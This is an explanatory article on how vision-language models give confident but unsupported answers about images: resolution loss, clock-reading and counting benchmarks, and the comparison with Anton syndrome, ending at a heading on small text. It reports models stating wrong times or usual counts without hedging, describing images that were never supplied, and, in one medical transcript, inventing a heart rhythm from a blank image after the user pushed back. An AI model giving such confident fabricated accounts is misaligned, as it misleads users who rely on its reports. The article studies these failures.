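# Confident answers about what multimodal models cannot see

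## What is a perceptual blind spot, and what does it mean to confabulate over one?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The chat assistants of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are built on such models, and people use them to read receipts, describe photographs, interpret charts and operate computers from screenshots. A model that explains a dense technical diagram may still misread a wall clock or miscount the chairs around a table. The makers acknowledge some of these limits. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, warns that the company's Claude models give only approximate counts and locations, and OpenAI lists small text, chess positions and counting among its models' weaknesses.

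A perceptual blind spot is a kind of visual question that a model often gets wrong even though the answer is plainly in the image. A model that cannot read a clock, for example, might admit the difficulty. It confabulates if it instead names a wrong time and describes the hands that supposedly show it, in the same even tone it uses for things it reads well.

### From pixels to words

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a kitchen, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, and asks what time it is. A round clock on the far wall, 300 pixels across, shows twenty to four.

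The service may first shrink the picture. Under Anthropic's published limits, Claude models from version 4.7 on would receive it at 2,576 by 1,449 pixels and older ones at 1,456 by 819, which makes the clock about 200 or 114 pixels across. If the tip of the minute hand is 120 pixels from the centre in the original, one minute moves it by about 12.6 pixels there, 8.4 on the newer models and 4.8 on the older ones. By default, OpenAI does not shrink a picture of this size for its GPT-6 Astra model, but a developer can choose a "low" detail setting that fits the image within 512 by 512 pixels. At that setting, the clock is 40 pixels wide and one minute moves the tip by less than two pixels.

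No later processing step can restore the information that shrinking an image removes. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) expresses this as a bound from information theory: I(Y; U(G) | q) ≤ I(Y; G | q). Here Y is the answer, G is the original image, U(G) is the resized image, and I measures how much one variable tells us about another, given the question q.

Next the software cuts the picture into square patches, 28 pixels on a side for Claude and 32 for GPT-6 Astra. On a newer Claude model the clock spans about seven patches, and the hand moves less than a third of a patch in a minute. The vision encoder, a neural network, turns the patches into lists of numbers and lets information pass between them. Many systems then merge neighbouring lists to save computation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how a small network in Alibaba's open model compresses each two-by-two block of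 features into one visual token, the list of numbers that the language model receives. Google's open Gemma 3 compresses more. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that it divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them into 256 visual tokens, so each token represents an area 56 pixels square. When the kitchen photograph is shrunk to 896 pixels wide, the clock is 70 pixels wide, only slightly wider than the area one token covers.

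An image tile of H by W pixels, split into patches of side P that are then merged in D by D blocks, yields HW/(D²P²) visual tokens. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) calls the merging an information bottleneck that designers accept for efficiency.

Researchers can measure how much fine detail survives encoding. The AllSpark Team fed striped patterns to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 2026 model. At eight pairs of light and dark stripes per visual token, the final tokens retained about 45% of the pattern's strength. But a simple linear method could reconstruct patterns from the final tokens only up to 0.77 stripe pairs per token, compared with more than 16 at the patch stage.

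The connector, the network that joins the encoder to the language model, can lose further visual detail. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and trained a second network to rebuild the encoder's output from the connector's output. When LLaVA was asked "What is the fifth number?" and wrongly answered 18, several of the image patches containing the answer were among the hardest to rebuild. They also checked whether images whose representations were close together before the connector stayed close after it. For LLaVA and Idefics2, roughly half of the neighbours changed. This does not necessarily make the representation poorer, since Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90% of its neighbour ordering and yet became better at finding similar images.

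The language model comes last. It receives the visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the question, and never receives the pixels themselves. It builds the reply one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece, then picking one and appending it. Detail can be lost even at this stage. The AllSpark Team made strips of 6 to 20 objects spread over ten visual-token positions and trained a linear classifier to read the count from the visual tokens. The classifier got every test strip right. On the same strips, the language model was right at least 93.3% of the time when there was less than one object per token, 26.7% of the time when there was exactly one, and never when there was more than one. The classifier had an easier task, since it chose among seven counts it had trained on, but its results show that the visual tokens contained the count.

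None of these losses makes the prose worse. The probabilities for the next word depend partly on the visual tokens and partly on the language prior, which is what a model expects from text and typical cases regardless of the image. When the visual tokens contain little information about the hands, the prior still supplies a well-formed sentence with a time in it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) rejects plausibility as a test of anything because language models are fluent by default and nearly every output passes. The probabilities might reflect the missing information by being spread over many different times instead of concentrated on one, but a user who sees only the finished sentence cannot see them.

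### The same clock, missing, covered and visible

If a user asks about an image that failed to upload, the only correct reply is that there is no image. A model may instead produce a mirage, which *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines as a description of visual input that does not exist, given without any sign of doubt.

Now suppose the photograph arrives but a coat hangs over the clock. The question is unanswerable because no viewer could settle it from this image. Tripathi (2026) sorts the causes in *VB*, a benchmark of what is and is not visible in photographs. Something may block the view, or the object may lie outside the frame, in the dark, or too far away. Some properties, such as a phone's PIN, are not visual at all. A question counts as answerable if a careful human could answer it from the photo with reasonable confidence, so its wording matters. When a coat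 covers the clock, the answer to "Is the clock face visible?" is no, but "Is it past three?" has no definite answer.

Only the third case, in which the clock is in plain view but the model cannot read it, is a true blind spot. In this case, the best reply is the correct time, and declining to answer is second best.

The covered clock is also a much easier test of self-knowledge than the visible one. The coat over the clock is in the picture, and a model can report it with the same skill it uses to report a table. When a model misreads the visible clock, nothing in the picture marks the problem, because the problem is in the model. A model that reliably declines to read covered clocks has shown that it can see the coat, so good results on unanswerable questions should not count as evidence that it can detect its own misreadings.

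The border between the two cases is less sharp than it looks in the example. When the kitchen clock is shrunk to 40 pixels across, a person may not be able to read it either, so the user has sent a readable clock but the encoder has received an unreadable one. It seems right to judge by the image the user sent, since the user will assume that the model has seen the same image. Fine print raises a similar problem, because the human standard depends on whether the viewer may zoom in. Tripathi puts cases that need magnification in a separate category.

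### What confabulation is

The systematic review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the word "confabulation" to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. It also records Bonhoeffer's 1901 distinction between spontaneous, dream-like inventions and a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. The gap-filling kind, now usually called provoked confabulation, can arise in answer to a question.

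*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, who has memory impairments from frontal brain damage. He has been married for thirty years and has four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he answers four months. Asked how he can then have four children, he says they are adopted. He gives both answers sincerely, filling a gap in his memory with a plausible claim and then defending it with another.

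A vision-language model confabulates when it gives a fluent, unhedged account of an image that its visual evidence does not support. The term does not imply intent to deceive, and the account need not be false. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that a confabulated memory lacks a causal link to what happened, so the person would seem to remember the same thing whatever had happened. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* also allows that a confabulation can happen to be true. A model that says the clock behind the coat shows twenty to four has confabulated even if the clock, once uncovered, does show that time.

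Bernecker's criterion also suggests how to tell confabulation from an ordinary error. If the minute hand is moved from the eight to the ten and the model's answer shifts by about ten minutes but stays a little off, the model is reading the hands badly, which is an ordinary error. If the answer stays the same, it was not based on the hands. Real replies will often be mixtures, with the hour taken from the image and the minutes from habit. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses a cruder check, labeling answers as grounded or not by comparing the model's replies with and without the picture. This comparison is only a proxy, because a model that did look at a picture of a typical scene can give the same reply it would have given without it.

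"Hallucination" is more common than "confabulation" and is used more loosely. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose reserving the word for confident wrong answers and dividing these into "semantic illusions", where some rewording of the question brings out the right answer, and "confabulations", where no rewording does. This tests whether a fact is accessible in what the model has learned. It fits images less well, because a fact such as the time on a kitchen clock is in the input and was never in the training data. *Confabulation* (2024) reports another argument for "confabulation", which is that "hallucination" suggests sensory experience. Both words come from psychiatry and make models sound more like people than they are.

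A lie needs an intention to deceive, and showing that a model's activations distinguish blank images from real ones falls well short of showing that intention. *To See or To Please* (2026) found this distinction in all nine models it tested, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. The probes told blank images from real ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99, yet the same models made up answers about blank images at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%. Information that a probe can find may play no part in how the model writes its reply. It is also far easier to tell a blank image from a photograph than a misread clock from one read correctly.

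### Anton syndrome and the eye's own blind spot

The closest human parallel is Anton syndrome, a rare neurological disorder. Patients have lost their sight through damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, though their eyes usually work, and they maintain that they can see. According to the case report *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes*, Gabriel Anton described patients who were blind or deaf and did not perceive it, and Joseph Babinski later introduced the word anosognosia for such unawareness.

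*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could give his name, the hospital and the month. When shown a pair of scissors, he reported seeing a white coat. When a doctor corrected him about a watch, he insisted he had named it correctly. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a patient who mistook a comb for a small exercise book and stuck to that answer when questioned.

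Michel and colleagues argue that to notice a visual deficit, a person must form an expectation of what they would see with normal vision, compare it with what they do see, and judge that the mismatch means something is wrong with their sight. Failure at any of these steps leaves the deficit unnoticed. False images alone are not enough to explain the unawareness, because people with Charles Bonnet syndrome know that their sight is impaired and that the vivid things they see are not there.

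Milder forms are common. Estimates of how many people with loss of half their visual field are unaware of it range from 19% to 88%, depending partly on how soon after the damage doctors test them. These patients rarely confabulate, and they often accept the deficit once a test shows it.

Healthy people have a small version of the problem. Each eye has a spot without receptors, where the optic nerve leaves, and the brain fills it in from the surroundings. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) showed 24 people two striped discs, one of them partly inside a blind spot, and asked which was striped throughout. When both looked continuous, the sensible choice was the disc in full view, since only the other could have an unseen break in its pattern. Instead, people showed a 15% preference for the filled-in disc. Two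 repetitions with new participants gave 12.5% and 13.2%. Filling-in doesn't explain all of this preference, because a control position above the blind spot also produced a preference of 6.6%. The blind spot added about six points to that.

Models resemble the human case in one important respect: when input fails, both keep reporting on the scene, filling the gap with what is usual or nearby without marking what they filled in. Michel and colleagues' three steps also apply. To detect that it cannot read the clock, a model would need some expectation of the input a legible clock provides, a comparison with the visual tokens it has, and a way for the result to reach the reply.

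The comparison with Anton syndrome fails in other respects. Anton patients have lost a sight they once had, while a model has never seen any better than it does now. The patients also hold firmly to their claims, which models often don't. In a transcript from *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a medical study, a model shown a blank image in place of a heart tracing correctly said that the image was empty. When the user asked whether it was sure, it described an irregular rhythm in detail. Two turns later, after the same prompt, it again reported an empty image and conceded that it had perhaps tried to see something that was not there. These replies look more like responses to conversational pressure than like a false conviction. The comparison also fits best when there is no visual input at all, as with the missing photograph. When a model misreads a clear clock, a person with half a visual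 field is probably the better analogy, because some of the evidence gets through.

### Four replies and how to score them

A model asked to read the visible clock can give the right time, give a wrong time confidently, give a wrong time with a warning, or abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the image does not allow an answer. A plain accuracy score treats the last three the same, though they have very different consequences for someone trying to catch a train.

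Tripathi's benchmark gives some credit for abstaining. The model states a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. A right answer scores that confidence, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores 0.25. The benchmark uses yes-or-no questions, but the example below applies its rule to the clock, with invented confidences.

| Reply to a clock that shows 3:40 | Stated confidence | Score |
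|---|---|---|
| "It is 3:40." | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "It is 8:18." (the hands swapped) | 0.95 | 0 |
| "Possibly 8:18, but the hands are hard to make out." | 0.40 | 0 |
| "There is a clock, but I cannot read it." | none | 0.25 |

A model scores best under this rule by always reporting full confidence, because a right answer earns more when confidence is higher, while a wrong answer gets the same score at any confidence. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess at full confidence earns 0.5 on average, twice the reward for abstaining. Tripathi partly compensates for this weakness with a separate score that measures whether more confident answers are more often right.

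Confidence comes in two forms, which can disagree. Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its reply, in words or as a number. Answer probability is the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to its answer. Calibration is how closely either one matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, four in five of the clock readings that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are correct. Rahnev notes in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* that people's confidence in perceptual tasks typically follows their accuracy, though experimenters have found many ways to make the two diverge.

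AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, such as right and wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers use it to evaluate stated confidence, answer probabilities and probe outputs. A perfectly calibrated model can still have an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if a model reads three clocks in ten correctly and states 30% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which three readings to trust.

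## Why do models misread analog clocks?

To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, tell the hour hand from the minute hand, judge where each one points and convert the two directions into a time. Mixing up the hands can put the answer off by hours, compared with minutes for a slip in judging the minute hand.

*Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) tested seven models on 62 clocks in six styles: ordinary dials, black dials, Roman numerals, arrow-shaped hands, dials without a second hand, and "easy" clocks set exactly on the hour. Gemini 2.0 did best, reading 22.6% exactly right, and GPT-4o came next with 8.1%. The largest possible error on a twelve-hour dial is six hours, so blind guesses are off by three hours on average. Gemini 2.0 was off by 1.8 hours on average, while the three open models were off by 3.0 to 3.1, no better than guessing. Leaving out the second hand did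 not help. All seven models misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00.

The prompt instructed the models to output only the time, so the study can't show whether they would otherwise have expressed doubt.

### ClockBench

ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, is a larger test. Safar designed 36 clock faces and set five times on each, for a total of 180 clocks. Some faces have Roman numerals, mirrored layouts or colourful backgrounds. Thirty-seven of the clocks show impossible times, so the model has to decide whether each clock shows a valid time and, if so, report it. In three further questions, the model has to add or subtract time, turn a hand through a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone. Safar keeps the full set private so it does not end up in training data.

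The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports on a test of five people and 11 models from six companies. The people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. For 61.7% of the clocks, no model gave the right time. The median error was three minutes for people, an hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest models.

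Accuracy fell to 3.2% on dials with Roman numerals. Second hands, mirrored layouts and colourful backgrounds also made clocks harder to read. Models did best on clocks with only an hour hand, at 23.6%, but Safar allowed larger errors on those. When a model read the time correctly, it almost always answered the three follow-up questions correctly too. Correct readings were rare and probably came mostly from the easier dials, but the follow-up arithmetic is the same whatever the dial looks like, so the main difficulty seems to be reading the clock.

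Scores have risen quickly since then. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL leads an older copy of the ClockBench leaderboard with 39.4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50.6% for GPT-5.4 High in March 2026, and Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7% by September. The human baseline is now 90.7%. Clock reading does not closely track general ability. In March, when GPT-5.4 High led, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 8.9%.

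The first and last figures in this series may not be strictly comparable. The launch scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of the 143 valid clocks (13.3% is 19 of them), while the later scores correspond to whole numbers out of all 180 (66.7% is 120). The later leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9% instead of 13.3%. A change in scoring probably explains only a few points of the rise.

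Newer models seem to read plain dials well. For *It's Always 10:10* (October 2026), Cazzaniga had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 report the hand positions on 2,394 dials to check which times image generators had drawn. The two models' readings fell into the same category, such as "correct" or "10:10", for 96.0% of the dials. Two models that make the same mistakes would also agree, but Cazzaniga didn't give either model the requested times. In one condition, their readings still matched all three requested times in 75% of the images. Shared mistakes could hardly produce those matches with requested times like 2:35 and 6:50. The dials were easy to read, though, because Cazzaniga had dropped two scenes in which they came out rotated or unreadable.

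General models still have more trouble with times that don't fall on a quarter hour. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a clock generator and checks its output with three automatic readers. On quarter-hour times, GPT-5.6 found both hands within six degrees of the requested time in 71.8% of images, Claude Opus 5 in 63.1% and a specialised clock-reading network in 77.7%. On 48 other times, the specialised network's figure was almost unchanged at 77.6%, but GPT-5.6's fell to 50.7% and Claude Opus 5's to 46.7%. If the generator drew both sets equally well, as the specialised network's results suggest, the two general models must have misread many more of the second set. Quarter hours may be easier because the minute hand points straight up, down or sideways, and because a guess at a round time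 is more likely to be right.

### Calling a clock impossible

xAI's Grok 4 came last at launch with 0.7%, which is one valid clock out of 143. It called 63.3% of the clocks invalid, or 114 of the 180, when only 37 were. Even if it caught every impossible clock, 77 of its 114 flags were false alarms, and it rejected 54% of the good clocks.

The Decoder calls the flagging random. Random flags at that rate would have caught about 23 of the 37 impossible clocks, with an AUROC of 0.5. If the flags caught all 37, the best case the totals allow, the AUROC would be about 0.73.

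Grok 4 had the most correct answers of any model because correctly calling a clock "invalid" counts as one. But a program that rejected every clock without looking would get 37 verdicts right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro read only 19 clocks correctly. The number of warnings a model gives therefore shows little about whether it can detect problems. A better measure is how much more often it warns when something is wrong than when nothing is.

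An answer of "invalid" also attributes the problem to the clock rather than to the model's ability to read it. Grok 4 gave this answer for at least 77 valid clocks. It may have misread the hands and then answered "invalid" because the positions it inferred were inconsistent with each other. The totals don't show whether this happened.

### Checking a reading against the picture

On a working clock, the position of the hour hand determines the position of the minute hand, which gives a model a way to catch its own mistakes. At h hours and m minutes, the hour hand is 30h + m/2 degrees clockwise from the 12, and the minute hand is 6m degrees clockwise from it. At 8:50, the hour hand is at 265 degrees and the minute hand is at 300.

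Suppose a model mixes up the two hands. It takes the hand at 300 degrees, which points exactly at the 10, for the hour hand, and the hand at 265 degrees for the minute hand, which gives 44 minutes. It answers 10:44. But at 10:44 the hour hand would be well on its way to the 11, at 322 degrees, not 300. A model that made this comparison would detect the error. If it then swapped the hands, it would get 8:50 with no mismatch.

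| Reading of a clock that shows 8:50 | Hour hand, as the model sees it | Hour hand, as that time requires | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:50 (correct) | 265° | 265° | 0° |
| 10:44 (hands swapped) | 300° | 322° | 22° |
| 9:44 (hands swapped, earlier hour chosen) | 300° | 292° | 8° |
| 9:50 (hour rounded up to the nearest numeral) | 265° | 295° | 30° |

The 9:44 row shows a limit of the check. A model that has swapped the hands can pick whichever hour fits best, which leaves a mismatch of at most 15 degrees, spread evenly from 0 to 15 over the twelve hours. The check has to allow for errors in the model's estimates of the angles, and the more error it allows, the more swapped readings it misses. A tolerance of three degrees would miss a fifth of them, and a tolerance of 7.5 degrees would miss half.

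*It's About Time* (2021) points out that the hands of an analog clock are partly redundant, because the hour hand's position gives some information about the minute hand's. The paper introduced a clock reader, trained with the help of synthetic images, that got 77% to 80% of clocks right on three sets of real images.

The check can mislead on hand-drawn clocks. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to read clocks from scanned cognitive tests. In one drawing, hands of similar length pointed to the 12 and the 4. The correct label was 12:20, but the model answered 4:00. If the upper hand points straight at the 12, 4:00 fits the drawing better, because a real hour hand is ten degrees past the 12 at 12:20. The paper classes the drawing as ambiguous, so this case is closer to an unanswerable question than to a blind spot.

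On a printed or manufactured dial, though, a reading that swaps the hour and minute hands usually contradicts something visible in the image. This makes clocks a useful test of self-knowledge, because the image contains evidence against the wrong answer as well as for the right one.

### Ten past ten

One proposed cause of the misreadings is that models are trained on too few images of clocks, and that too many of those images show the same time. Cazzaniga describes how watch advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades, a setting that experiments link to a more positive response to the product. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) argue that training sets collected from the web are also skewed towards 10:10.

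The bias toward 10:10 is easiest to see in image generators. Cazzaniga asked 52 of them for three clocks without specifying a time, and in 67% of the images all three showed 10:10. When the prompt gave the times in digits, 20 current generators drew all three clocks correctly in only 34% of images. Two of them, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, drew every requested time, so the bias is not inevitable. The results are consistent with the idea that pictures of clocks at other times are scarce, but they do not prove where the bias comes from, and they concern drawing clocks rather than reading them.

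The Edinburgh study found the same pattern in models reading clocks. For one clock showing 12:53, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-o1 and Qwen2 answered 10:10, and a fifth model answered 10:09. Saxena and colleagues print six sample clocks, one from each style, and Qwen2 answered 10:10 for five of them, usually adding ten seconds. Its answers hardly changed with the position of the hands, so they were confabulations, not slightly inaccurate readings. Language priors also bias models towards typical answers in counting.

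Training on more examples helps models read clocks, as it should if scarce examples are the cause. An early version of GPT-4o consistently failed on synthetic clocks that Fu and colleagues had made, but it read new clocks of the same kind well after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. *Time Wizard* fine-tuned a model of only 450 million parameters on 2,796 clock photographs, which took 142 seconds on one chip. On 200 photographs held back from the same collection, the model read 59.0% to within a minute, as well as GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort and much better than Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison favours the small model, which had trained on photographs from the same source, but it still suggests that a model does not need to be large to read a clock if it has trained on enough examples.

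### Which hand is which

Fu and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and found that more training examples do not help equally with every clock. The model could already read their ordinary synthetic clocks. They made two altered versions, one with a distorted dial, as in a Salvador Dalí painting, and one with thinner hands ending in arrowheads. They tested the model on each version with clocks set to 150 random times, fine-tuned it on 300 more examples of each, and tested it again.

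| Clock | Average error before fine-tuning | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Distorted dial | 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 minutes | 48 minutes |

GPT-4.1 made much larger errors on clocks with thin hands than on clocks with a bent dial, even though the bent dial looks like the bigger change. This was because it mixed up the hands on 45 of the thin-handed clocks, which it never did on the ordinary ones. It was off by an average of 2.8 hours on those 45, and by about 15 minutes on the 99 where it told the hands apart. The researchers could not classify the remaining six. The 45 mix-ups account for more than four fifths of the total error. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to identify the hands by their thickness, which doesn't work when both are thin.

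Even when GPT-4.1 did not swap the hour and minute hands, it misjudged the hour hand's direction by 7.3 degrees on thin-handed clocks, compared with 2.4 on ordinary ones. With errors that large, the consistency check would miss nearly half of all swaps. To test whether the thin shape itself was hard to see, the researchers showed the model a single hour hand and asked which minute mark it pointed to. The errors were 6.5 degrees for the normal shape and 8.1 for the thin one, a small difference. They conclude that uncertainty about one part of the picture makes the model worse at other parts it could otherwise handle. This is plausible, but the two tasks are not directly comparable. The model did much worse on a lone normal hand than on the same hand in a complete clock, so the tasks differ in more than the number of hands.

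According to Stanford HAI, the model fine-tuned on 5,000 synthetic clocks in the journal version of the study again improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with unfamiliar features. *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi et al., 2026) reports a training method that substantially improved clock reading under real-world conditions. The method targets confusion between the hands, using readings that swap the hands as examples of what to avoid.

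### Where the hand points

Models may find it hard to judge the direction of a short hand, even when it is the only hand. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks and Why That's Important* (2026), a blog post written with help from Claude, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a half-circle of letters with one pointer. When the pointer reached the letters, Opus named the right letter in all 185 trials and Sonnet in 94%. When it covered only half the distance, Opus was right in 53% of trials and Sonnet in 27%, and some answers were in the opposite direction. An hour hand normally stops well short of the numerals, so the models would have to extend its line across the gap, which people do easily.

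Under this explanation, a clock with two long hands should be easy to read, but both models were right only 58% of the time, because the hands now looked alike and the models swapped them. The experimenter then made the hour hand red and the minute hand blue and told the models which was which. The swaps essentially disappeared, and accuracy rose to 86% for Sonnet and 76% for Opus. These percentages come from ten clock times with five trials each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the change in the kind of error is more informative.

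Most of the remaining errors came from rounding the hour hand to the nearest numeral instead of reading the one it had last passed. Both models read 7:45 as 8:45 and 11:40 as 12:40. On a clock that shows 8:50, the same mistake gives 9:50. This is the easiest error in the table above to catch, because the hour hand is 30 degrees from where it would be at 9:50.

The models could state the correct rule when asked, so the experimenter added it to the prompt. Both models then read 11:40 correctly in all five trials. But both started reading 1:15 as 12:15 every time, apparently going back one numeral too far. Sonnet's overall accuracy dropped from 86% to 82%, while Opus's rose from 76% to 80%.

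## How well do models count, read small text and judge where things are?

Models have trouble with thin shapes that are close together or crossed, as a clock's hands can be, even on a plain white background. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) introduced BlindTest, seven tasks that use only simple lines, shapes and letters. They expected people to get every question right. Four leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) averaged 58.07%, while guessing would score 24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%.

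Those models and their scores are long out of date, but the wrong answers are still instructive. In one task, two lines with a single bend each run across a white square, and the model has to say whether they cross zero, one or two times. The models averaged 56.84% and tended to score lower when the lines ran close together. In another task, five to nine rings overlap in two rows, as in the Olympic logo, and the models averaged 39.44%.

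To count the rings, a model has to treat each one as a separate object even where the outlines cross. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have failed at this step, since it counted 66% of the overlapping sets correctly but all of them once the rings were far enough apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended strongly to answer "5", the number of rings in the Olympic logo. That answer made up 99.74% of its errors on images with more than five rings, and spacing the rings further apart did not fix the problem. Its score of 20.25% is almost exactly what a program would get by answering "5" every time, since each of the five possible counts came up equally often.

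A model that cannot separate the rings should still give a count close to the correct one. If it instead gives the usual number whatever the picture shows, it is confabulating.

### Picking out the objects

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on photographs and on black dots, where no number is more usual than another. They found the largest number of dots each model could count exactly at least 80% of the time. The table shows seven of the nine models.

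| Model | Most dots counted reliably | Photos of 2–10 objects, exact counts | Photos of 8–80 objects, exact counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 58.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62.2% | 11% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74.4% | 22% |

Some of the dot limits are very uncertain. The plausible range is 6 to 50 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 3 to 20 for Grok 4.20. Even so, the models clearly differ a lot. Some can count past ten and others fail before ten, so a general statement like "AI can't count past ten" doesn't describe them all accurately.

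Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly in all 50 dot images in the shared test, which had up to 60 dots each, but in only about half of the photographs, which had 8 to 80 objects each. It can evidently count that high, so most of its errors on the photographs must come from failing to pick out the objects.

When models miscount dense scenes, they mostly do so by missing objects. Jia and colleagues saw this in a condition where the models placed a numbered mark on each object as they counted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite marked 24 of the 25 apples in one photograph and answered 24. Across dots and photographs, for every 100 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash missed 14.5, marked 1.3 twice and placed 12.6 marks where there was no object. These false marks can offset missed objects in the total, so a correct total doesn't prove that a model counted the right things.

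Depth makes objects harder to pick out. In one task from BedBench, the benchmark in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a model sees an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides and must count the blocks of each colour. A wrong count for any colour makes the whole answer wrong. People got 93.3% right, and the best of 16 models got 7.2%.

Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0% on the solid objects and 52.4% when the same blocks lay side by side as flat tiles. Many of its remaining errors on the flat version came from confusing gold with yellow rather than from miscounting. Treating the two as one colour raises the flat score to 89.8%, but the score on the solid objects only to 6.0%. The flat version removes several difficulties at once, including hidden blocks and the need to match two views, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

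### Answering with the usual number

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models count when a picture differs from what is usual. They used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals, producing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, and asked five models to count the legs. The models averaged 2.12% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none right. All five scored 100% on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects.

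The researchers made similar changes to logos, flags, chessboards and other things. When shown a shoe with a fourth Adidas stripe, the models typically answered "3". They averaged 17.05% accuracy across seven kinds of image, and 75.70% of their answers were the wrong answer the researchers had predicted. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether an altered animal had four legs, they were right 25.11% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out later in 2025, did similarly poorly.

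Scores this low can't come from poor vision alone. A model that saw the legs badly would sometimes say five by accident, but these models almost never do, so they must be answering from what they know about dogs in general. Some of the images were also hard for people, whose scores under time pressure ranged from about 45% to about 96%.

The expected answer can come from a pattern within the image as well as from knowledge of the world. Some images showed grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a simple pattern, except in one cell. The models could not have memorised these grids, because the researchers had invented them, yet 43.45% of the answers about the odd cell fitted the pattern around it. Context also matters in the other images. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose to 38.14% and the rate of predicted wrong answers fell to 35.12%.

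*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Sixteen models, with reasoning turned off, chose from four possible counts. They averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although they saw each picture for only a few seconds. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the models on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% on the altered ones.

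The jump from 2.12% to 49.5% is not a clean measure of progress, because CounterCount covers many things besides legs, and some of its changes, such as two extra tails on a cat, are easier to spot than one extra leg. The multiple-choice format explains little of the difference, since the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

On altered pictures, 77% of the wrong answers were the usual number, compared with about a third expected from random choices among the three wrong options. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if the models were just bad at counting, their errors would be spread over different numbers. This is convincing for most of the errors, but probably not all. On altered pictures with two or more of the counted part, accuracy falls from 69% when the right answer is two to 20% when it is seven or more, while normal pictures show no such decline.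 Models probably do count worse as the numbers grow, but can still be right on normal pictures by giving the usual number.

Models overlook missing parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual number for 64–67% of the pictures with something removed, compared with 22–36% of those with something added. Accuracy on altered pictures also varied by subject, with 20% for insects and other bugs and 82% for housing.

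Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must recognise the parrot in the picture and then give the usual number for parrots. A warning that some images were digitally altered raised average accuracy only slightly, to 53.8%.

### Letters a few pixels tall

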